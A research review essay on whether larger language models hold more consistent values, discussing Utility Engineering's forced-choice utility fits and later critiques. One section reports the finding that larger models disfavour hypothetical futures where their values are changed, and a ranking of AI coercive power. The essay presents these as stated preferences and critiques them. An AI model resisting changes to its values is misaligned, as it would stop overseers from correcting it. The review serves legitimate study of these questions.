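# Does greater capability make language models more consistent in their values?

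## Capability, values and consistency: what is being compared

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models for career advice, moral opinions and decisions on their behalf, and the answers favour some considerations over others. Researchers have therefore begun to study which values a model shows, whether those values hold steady, and whether they hold steadier in larger and more capable models. They disagree about the last point. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested a 2025 claim that coherent values emerge as models grow. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because "capable", "value" and "consistent" can each mean several things.

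### How developers build a language model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets these numbers in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining for these models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by training on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then by a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer requests.

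The model learns that habit in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on requests paired with example answers. In preference optimization, it trains on judgments about which of two answers is better. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization drops the second network. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

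These stages take little computation compared with pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early model of this kind from OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 units of computation and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3 (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The part of training that taught the model how to treat a request therefore used less than two per cent of the computation, and was guided by the judgments of about forty people.

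Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning mode is a setting in which the model does this. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the same weights can work with reasoning on or off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when reasoning is off, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking block, and the model answers directly because it has trained on such cases.

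A switch like that is useful to researchers because nothing else changes. Differences between two separately trained models are harder to interpret. Olmo 3, for example, comes in a Think version and an Instruct version. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model starts from an early checkpoint (a saved version) of the Think model and then trains on about 2.2 million further examples, which come from other sources and contain no reasoning traces. If the two models differ in their values, the cause could as easily be the data as the reasoning.

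### What counts as a value

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's answer to a subjective question. If a user complains that a job does not match the role they were promised, a model that suggests reshaping the role shows the value of personal agency, while one that suggests using the time to learn new skills shows the value of professional growth. They infer these values from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's inner nature. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, similarly define AI values as behavioural traits that generated text can express. They are wary of questionnaires designed for people, since an item about wanting to enjoy life's pleasures presumes a respondent with preferences about the world.

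A model's values, in this behavioural sense, are patterns in its choices, judgments and conduct. The definition does not require the model to have experiences.

Other definitions are stricter. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows up across diverse contexts. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) assumes that consistency is a necessary condition for having a value at all. This is reasonable, since nobody would say a person had a commitment if it vanished whenever the question was reworded. But if stability is part of the definition, a model whose answers shift has no values to be inconsistent about, which makes it awkward to ask whether capability makes values more consistent. The behavioural sense lets researchers measure consistency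 without assuming it, though a pattern found in one test may reflect little beyond that test.

### Consistency, robustness and goodness

Value consistency is the degree to which a model expresses or applies the same values when irrelevant features of the situation change. It is hard to decide which features are irrelevant. Moore and colleagues choose four kinds of change: the wording of a question, which of several related questions on a topic is asked, the format (multiple choice or open-ended), and the language. For each version of a question, they take the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They then find the central distribution and compute the versions' average distance from it. A score of zero means the probabilities are the same in every version. With two possible answers, a complete reversal scores about 0.46.

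They do not expect the same level of agreement everywhere. Someone may object to euthanasia morally without wanting the law to forbid it, so answers within a topic can differ for good reason. Variation between contexts can also be harmless. Huang and colleagues found that the value they label "healthy boundaries" appears disproportionately when people ask for relationship advice, which is where one would want it. In some uses consistency is a fault, such as when a model has to imitate the spread of opinion in a population.

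The robustness of a model's values is how well they survive influences that could change them. A consistency test can miss this. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on survey answers typical of American Republicans or Democrats. Some copies leaned Republican after both training stages, while others leaned Democratic after the first and Republican after the second. Liu and colleagues then scaled down the weight changes from the second stage. Almost none of the Republican answers flipped in the copies that had leaned Republican throughout, compared with 48 per cent in the copies that had switched. This is not very surprising, since weakening the second stage exposes the effects of the first. But a consistency score taken before the weights were scaled down would not have revealed the difference.

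Consistency and robustness don't make a model's values good. A model that lies in every situation is consistent, and it is worse if its values are also robust, so that further training cannot stop it from lying. Consistent values may also not be robust, since a model that is honest in every test may still change after brief training. Ajayi and colleagues make a related distinction between reasonable values, which a pluralistic society could accept, and coherent values, and argue that trust requires both.

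### Disturbances, from shallow to deep

Researchers test whether a model's values hold by making several kinds of change, some of which affect the model more deeply than others. The shallowest is rewording a question without changing its meaning. Researchers can also change the task, so that a model that endorsed privacy in a survey now has to write an essay or handle somebody's files. In a long conversation, the model processes a growing record of earlier turns before each reply, and its persona, the character it presents, may drift from where it began. None of these changes alters the model's weights, so a new conversation starts from the same model.

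Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry into every later conversation. Model editing makes small, targeted changes to the weights, meant to alter a single fact or behaviour, and the concern is that other facts or behaviours may change too. Steering falls between prompting and training. A researcher adds a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

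A model that resists changes to its weights may not resist prompts and steering. In the models Liu and colleagues studied, resistance to prompts and steering depended largely on how clear a preference the first training stage had left, while resistance to weight changes depended on whether later stages had altered that preference. A result about one kind of disturbance therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

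### Stand-ins for capability

Capability means how well a model performs on tasks. Researchers approximate it with measures such as parameter count, benchmark score, model generation, and whether reasoning mode is on.

Parameter count is the simplest measure to compare, but it can be badly misleading. Ettinger and colleagues list scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, for several models with 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6, Qwen 2.5 scored 15.7, and OLMo 2 Instruct scored 4.6. Türkoğlu describes two older cases in which a smaller model did better than a larger one. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher but was trained on more text with the same amount of computation, and it scored 67.6 per cent on a broad knowledge test to Gopher's 60.0. Human raters also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter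 GPT-3.

Even the parameter count can be ambiguous, because some models use only some of their parameters to process each token. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion per token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Companies also may not publish a count. Moore and colleagues' list of the models they tested leaves the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o blank.

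Benchmark scores measure capability more directly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A single index makes sense only if benchmarks mostly agree, and Epoch AI found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It cautions that the correlation depends on which models are included, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

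Benchmark scores agree only in part. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. A weaker second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on tasks that involve operating a computer and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Two models with equal index scores can therefore have quite different strengths, and if value consistency depends on one particular skill, the index will obscure that relationship.

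A newer model can match a larger, older one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs as well as the previous generation's 14-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion one as well as the old 72-billion one. A new generation also brings new data and training methods, so newer models differ in more than task performance. Reasoning raises performance without changing the model's weights. In an early demonstration that Türkoğlu describes, prompts containing worked examples raised a 540-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. Which of two models counts as more capable can therefore depend on their reasoning settings.

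### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave an early account in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student trained on "soft targets", the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible answer, which carry far more information than the correct answer alone. With 3 per cent of the training data, a speech recogniser reached 44.5 per cent accuracy from ordinary labels and 57.0 per cent from soft targets, compared with 58.9 per cent from ordinary labels on the full data.

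Developers now routinely distil the small models in a family from larger ones, which confounds simple comparisons by size. The two Qwen3 flagships, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training. The models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters instead trained first on a flagship's responses, then on their own responses, learning to match the flagship's token probabilities. This took about a tenth of the computing time. In a plot of value consistency against size for this family, both size and post-training method therefore change between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller models may also resemble one another because they share teachers.

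The direction of the distortion is unclear. Liu and colleagues found that student models picked up a teacher's political and religious leanings even from its answers to mathematics problems, which suggests that distillation could make small models resemble large ones and hide a real effect of size. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) stresses the opposite risk, that a student can match its teacher's general performance without reproducing all of its behaviour. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may leave small models more coherent than their teachers, but say that this needs more research.

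Other relationships between models cause similar problems. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Meta's Llama. They treat the five Qwen models as separately pretrained, but the two smaller Llama models derive from the largest, so the three Llama sizes are not independent evidence of a trend.

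### Why a correlation across companies cannot isolate size

Suppose that someone tests thirty models from six companies and finds that the more capable ones have more consistent values. This would not show that capability produces consistency, because the same correlation would appear if capability had no effect but the company with the strongest models also trained hardest for a fixed character.

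Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) point out in *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study of forecasting, that a capability index is correlated with release date, preference training, architecture and each company's alignment practices. To address this, they adjusted statistically for the company and repeated the analysis within one company's line of models. They also compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, which let them vary size while keeping the type of training the same, and the reverse. This design is about the best available for released models, although the post-trained versions still combine several kinds of training.

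Comparing models within one family reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of compressed small models, notes that one cannot tell from released weights how much data or computation went into each size. Olmo 3's data is public, but the family has only two sizes, too few to show the shape of a trend.

The way values are measured can also make models seem to differ more than they do. A weak model may hold a value and still fail the test for it. Moore and colleagues found that smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, tended to choose an option because of its position in the list, which can look like inconsistent opinion. Numerical precision can also change results. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran models with less precise arithmetic, about one in ten of their test conversations received a different label. Lower precision saves memory, so it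 is most attractive for the largest models, and a careless comparison can confuse the effect of size with the effect of rounding. Merrill and colleagues avoided this by using the same precision for all their Llama models.

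## Whether a model's choices fit a single ranking

The claim that coherent values emerge as models grow comes mainly from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the more capable models' choices came closer to fitting a single ranking. They concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Other researchers have since reproduced the central measurement on newer models but disagree about how much it reveals.

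### From forced choices to a utility model

Mazeika and colleagues wrote roughly 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the world, such as a ten per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. Others concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending an hour writing about Hume. In each prompt, the researchers presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B".

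They gave the model each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. If a model picked the fall in poverty over the kayak ten times in one order and eight times in the other, its choice probability for the fall in poverty would be 0.9. Using a probability allows for models, like people, not always answering the same question the same way.

Testing all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes would take a lot of computation, so the researchers began with a random selection of pairs and fitted a provisional ranking. They then added pairs whose outcomes were close together in that ranking and had appeared in few comparisons so far, refitting after each round. Finally, they checked the ranking against choices they had left out of the fitting.

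The fitting uses a Thurstonian model, a kind of utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the appeal of an outcome as a quantity that varies around an average from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has a mean utility μx and a variance σx², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and the variances sum to 1, the language model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. If the variances sum to 4, the denominator is 2 and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. Whatever the variances are, x wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. The means therefore give a single ranking, and the variances let individual choices depart from it.

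### Completeness, transitivity and cycles

A ranking can represent a chooser's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold for a finite list of outcomes, it is always possible to number the outcomes so that the preferred one in any pair has the higher number.

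A forced choice cannot test completeness directly, because the model has to pick an option even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, measured as the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from one half. More capable models were more decisive. However, the formal definition of completeness allows for indifference, and the researchers acknowledge that decisive choices might still follow no consistent order.

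To test whether a model's preferences fit a ranking, the researchers looked for cycles in randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, or triads. A triad contains three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, which makes eight patterns. Two of these are cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, or the reverse. A model that answered at random would therefore produce cycles in 25 per cent of triads on average. A perfectly decisive model would average the same rate if a coin toss had fixed its choice for each pair in advance, because all eight patterns would still be equally likely.

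In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Their answers to these questions are not arbitrary, and decisiveness alone could not have produced such a low rate.

The high rates of cycles in small models are harder to interpret. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes but follows that ranking only with probability p on each choice. Its sampled choices then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 24 per cent when p is 0.6, 9 per cent when p is 0.9 and about 1 per cent when p is 0.99. A model that follows a ranking weakly can therefore produce almost as many cycles as a model with no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in sampled preferences, so some of the fall in cycles probably just reflects the rise in decisiveness.

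The same problem affects their main measure, which is how accurately the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting. To compute it, they reduced each choice probability to a winner and a loser. When a pair is near 50–50, the winner is largely luck, and no ranking can predict it. Accuracy rose steadily with capability, but it would have risen somewhat even if the larger models had the same ranking as the smaller ones and were only more definite about it.

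### Trends with benchmark score

Nearly all of these comparisons use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects, to measure capability. Several other properties also changed with MMLU scores.

An agent has the expected-utility property if the value it places on a gamble equals the average value of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the weighted average for its prizes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. This was also true when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, one outcome was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, and the prizes were victories by particular candidates. In that version, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of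 the gap was −0.68, so differences in score account for a little under half of the variation in the gap across models.

Another test examined means and ends, using 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting points could lead to either of two endings, with stated probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting points more closely matched those of the endings they were likely to lead to. The match was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. This suggests that the models' general knowledge of how things turn out shapes their answers, since a fixed list of liked and disliked phrases would not produce this result.

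The rankings of capable models also resembled one another more than those of weak models did. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data. But part of the difference may come from noise in the measurements. Two noisy copies of the same ranking correlate less well than two clean copies, so models could appear to converge only because their answers became less noisy.

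Larger models tended to give a lower rank to outcomes in which an AI would gain coercive power, though a few high-scoring models did not. The ranking of non-coercive power showed no trend. When choosing between money now and more money later, larger models came closer to the typical human pattern, in which each further month of delay matters less than the one before.

These results share a weakness with other comparisons across companies. Mazeika and colleagues count 23 models in their main text, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and list 33 in an appendix. All 33 are chat models, so the study has no base models to help separate the effect of size from that of post-training. The list includes seven sizes each of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, which would allow comparisons within a family, but the main trends pool all the models.

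MMLU is also an awkward measure for this purpose because both its questions and the preference questions have lettered options. A model that handles lettered options badly will score lower on MMLU and give erratic preferences, whatever its values. Moore and colleagues found this kind of failure in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is one of the models in the appendix.

### Preferences about future changes in values

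One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues bears more directly on the robustness of values. They took pairs in which a model ranked one outcome above another and, for each pair, wrote a new outcome describing a future in which the model's preference had flipped. They measured the severity of each reversal by the gap between the two original utilities, then had the model compare the reversals with the other outcomes on the list. The score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and its utility, so a low score means that the model especially disfavours futures in which its strongest preferences have changed.

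Scores fell as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues describe larger models as less willing to accept changes to their values, but they also say the results "do not indicate that present-day models actively resist interventions". The experiment measured which descriptions the models said they preferred, and gave them no opportunity to prevent anything.

Even as a finding about stated preference, this result has other possible explanations. A disinterested observer would also object more to a future in which an AI preferred an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty than to one in which its preferences about boats had changed. The score therefore does not distinguish attachment to one's own values from a sensible opinion about which values an AI should have. Also, if a small model's utilities are noisy, the correlation will be near zero even if the model has the same aversion as a large one.

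The study also found that training could change a model's preferences. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer as people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. After two passes through about 10,000 questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions had risen from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The researchers fine-tuned only this one small model, so the result doesn't show whether a larger one would have changed less.

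### Order effects as a sign of indifference

A model's choice can depend more on an option's position than on its content. When two outcomes were close in appeal, GPT-4o often answered "A" in both orders, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Critics took this to mean that the supposed preferences were an artefact of the format. Averaging over both orders removes the effect from the data, because a model that always says "A" chooses each outcome half the time and receives a score of 0.5, but that may not be the right score.

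Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always picking option A when they have to give an answer. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" both times, so it chose by position at an amount where one would expect the two options to be about equally attractive. They also report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models.

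The example is convincing for that pair and that model. The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. A position habit is unrelated to the outcomes, so removing it would improve the fit whatever caused the habit. A small model that always said "A" because it could not follow the comparison would also score 0.5 and count as indifferent.

Averaging over both orders of the options hardly affects the results for the largest models, in which order effects are rare. It affects the trend across model sizes more, because order effects are most common in weak models and averaging makes them look like a lack of preference. If measured consistency rises with size, larger models could therefore have firmer preferences, or they could be better at reading and comparing two options.

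### What a forced answer leaves out

When a model can answer only "A" or "B", it has no way to indicate that it has no preference or that the answer depends on something. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the most widely reported result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a rating scale. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

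They conclude that the hierarchy of countries was largely a product of the question format. They note that their method differs from the original because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. The neutral answer also may not be the more revealing one. Developers train chat models to treat people equally, and Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that a model may deny such a preference when asked about it directly. An indifferent model should also have split its forced choices evenly when they were averaged over both orders, but something tilts the choices, perhaps only slightly.

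The calculation of exchange rates can make a slight bias look large. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. When d is 0.5, the rate is about 2.7 if a is 0.5 and about 12 if a is 0.2. A small a means that the model's choices respond only weakly to the number of lives. A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from a strong bias between countries or from a very different fault, a mild bias combined with near-indifference to the number of lives.

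Neutral answers are common beyond this example. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models, which could name an option or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". On questions about stated preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. "Depends" can be a reasonable answer to a moral question, and it does not imply that the model would choose at random if given more detail. But a complete ranking includes many choices that the model would not have made if it could have answered neutrally.

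The prompt's wording is also ambiguous. It describes the options as observations and asks which implied state of the world is preferable. One could read this as asking which event to bring about or which news would be more welcome, and the answers can differ. For example, news that a doctor has cured somebody of a rare disease is good, but it also implies that the disease is present. Someone deciding whether to cure the patient would already know that.

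Mazeika and colleagues checked whether changes to the prompt altered the rankings. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed long records of software work before the question. The utilities before and after each change correlated strongly, so the rankings are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one prompt. However, the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they cannot show a trend with capability. Every version still required a choice between two outcomes.

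### One ranking or several

The models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven more recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four sets of outcomes. One set consisted of policies, and the other three of numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and no model scored below 88.9 per cent on any set.

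This is a solid replication of the finding that a single ranking fits a model's choices. It gives no evidence that the fit keeps improving with size, because the model averages varied so little, from 93.4 to 95.6 per cent. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6. The outcomes may also have been easier to rank than the original ones, since many pairs differ in the number of lives saved.

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether coherence rises with capability, and found no rise when they varied how good each option was. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers a wider range of models than *Utility Engineering* and uses revealed preferences between real-world tasks, whereas the earlier study used stated preferences. The models' behaviour diverged when they acted as agents in free-form experiments, so models with similar rankings may still act differently.

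Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether one ranking is the right summary of a model's choices. They tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders for every pair. Two sets had factual answers (the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes). In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, a dilemma from a large public experiment called the Moral Machine.

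Their test requires more than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time, and y over z 80 per cent of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. This follows if each item has a fixed score and every choice adds the same kind of random noise. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers analysed one wording and one order at a time. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but would strongly favour sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

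The result does not directly refute the Thurstonian model, because Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own variance, and an outcome whose appeal varies widely can break the 80 per cent rule without changing the order of the means. But no choice of variances can produce a real cycle like the one in GPT-OSS, because under the Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

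Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and that any given answer follows one of them. A well-known example from voting theory is similar. If one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. A statistical model with several rankings matched or beat one with a single ranking at predicting held-out choices in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

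The number of rankings needed to fit a model's choices did not consistently fall as models got larger. On the Moral Machine, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. Chawla and colleagues read this as consistent with improvement at scale. But OLMo 3 7B needed fewer than GPT-OSS 20B, and on the jokes the larger Gemma model needed about three rankings while the smaller needed one. Cycles also appeared in factual questions. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in another. Inconsistent choices can evidently come from confusion about an item as well as from competing values.

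These findings can be reconciled with a cycle rate below 1 per cent. The outcomes used to measure that rate range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, so any competent reader would order many of the pairs the same way, and a random triad usually contains outcomes that are far apart in value. The people in the Moral Machine, by contrast, differ in little more than age, sex, health and occupation. A model can rank very different outcomes reliably and still be inconsistent about similar ones, which are the cases where someone is most likely to want its opinion.

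Even if a model's utilities put options in the correct order, the sizes of those utilities may be wrong. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate how much a described person would pay for various items. The difference between two such estimates should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. These judgments concerned someone else's preferences, so they are not direct evidence about a model's own values, but they are a reason to be cautious about exchange rates, which depend on the size of utilities as well as their order.

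### From a ranking to a goal

Mazeika and colleagues also suggest that larger models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions, which is a stronger claim than that a ranking fits their choices. The fit alone cannot establish this, because a ranking can describe choices without causing them. For example, a program that always picked the outcome that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and a utility model would predict its choices perfectly, but nobody would say it had goals.

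They reply to this kind of objection partly with evidence from questions that have free-form answers. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, and compared the answer with the utilities they had fitted for all the paintings. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6 per cent of the time.

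This answers the objection that the preferences exist only in forced choices, but both methods still ask about a hypothetical situation. The agreement might also come from a painting's fame rather than from a goal. A famous painting is likely to come up in a free answer and to win a forced choice, and a larger model knows better which paintings are famous.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate some quantity from a network's internal activity. These probes estimated the utility of an outcome from the activity it produced. They were more accurate in larger models, and in the largest they came close to the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. Information about utility is therefore present inside the model in a fairly simple form, but a probe cannot show whether the model uses that information when it acts.

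Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking affects the quality of its work. After fitting utilities for their seven models, they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models then compared the entries without seeing the promise.

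The models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, although they should have if the rankings worked as incentives. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The task was sensitive enough to detect an effect. Telling the models how important it was to do well produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 per cent of the time.

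In one other condition, however, the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, and the entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. The consequences of a task can evidently affect how well a model performs it, at least when its developers probably trained it to avoid such consequences. The finer distinctions in the fitted ranking did not affect performance.

Effort is also only one way a preference could show up in behavior. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for two charities but donate to only one. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which a model's measured preferences predicted which donations it recommended and which requests it refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

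## Whether preferences keep their order when an option improves

A ranking that fits a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes can still mispredict its choices when one of those outcomes changes. Ajayi and colleagues looked for such failures by making outcomes better or worse in small steps. Suppose a model prefers outcome A to outcome B. If A improves in the respect that made it attractive, the model should also prefer the improved version, A+, to B. A model that prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+, has a preference cycle.

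They found many failures, even in very capable models, and the failures did not steadily decrease with model size. However, these findings depend heavily on how their main score treats cases where improving an option leaves its win rate unchanged.

### Building the ladders

The outcomes came from *Utility Engineering*. Ajayi and colleagues removed those with no natural scale from worse to better, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College, and those that vary only in number, such as gifts of money. For each remaining outcome, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 named the property that made it more or less attractive, then wrote three worse versions and three better ones. This gave each outcome a seven-step ladder, with the original at step 4.

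One ladder varies the intensity of happiness. At step 4, a human is happy for ten minutes. At step 1, the person feels faintly content, and at step 7 they are happier than they have ever been, enough to laugh or cry involuntarily.

Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked all 146 in three ways. It compared every pair of steps within a ladder, in both orders, and had to prefer the higher step at least 95 per cent of the time. It also had to put the seven shuffled steps back in exactly the right order. Finally, it compared each step with the next ten times, looking for changes in anything other than the intended property. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

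The last check was lenient because the researchers did not count an inconclusive result against a ladder. GPT-5.5 judged all six steps up to be clean in only 9 of the 146 ladders and found strong evidence of a fault in 22. The results for the other 115 were inconclusive, so some steps may change more than one thing.

Each model then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. Each pair appeared in 20 trials, ten in each order, which produced about 420,000 answers per model. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, p1 to p7, where p5, for example, is the share of trials in which the model chose step 5 over the statement. Each model has 3,000 such curves.

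### Strict monotonicity and looser measures

The main score is strict monotonicity, the percentage of curves that never fall:

p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p3 ≤ p4 ≤ p5 ≤ p6 ≤ p7

For example, the curve 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes. If the fifth value were 0.45 instead of 0.65, the curve would fail, because the model would choose step 5 less often than step 4. This would also create a cycle, because the model would prefer step 4 to the comparison statement and the statement to step 5, but would normally prefer step 5 to step 4 when comparing them directly.

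A curve fails if it drops at any of its six steps. If each step had a 92 per cent chance of avoiding a drop, independently of the others, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass. A low score can therefore come from fairly rare errors.

Ajayi and colleagues also used looser measures. Isotonic regression finds the never-falling curve closest to the observed one, and its R² is the share of the variation that this fitted curve explains. In the failing example above, the fitted curve replaces both 0.55 and 0.45 with 0.50, and R² is still 0.99. They also fitted a never-rising curve and kept the better fit, so even a curve that fell at every step would score 1. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks the individual trials for a reliable upward trend across the seven steps. A small dip hardly affects the result if the model chooses the top steps far more often than the bottom ones.

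As a further check, the researchers fitted a formula to most of the data and used it to predict the remaining choices from the step number and the comparison statement. They then did the same with the step numbers shuffled. The real step numbers gave significantly better predictions for 95.1 per cent of the combinations of model and ladder. The models do respond to the improvements, but their preference for an option can rise overall and still fall between some steps.

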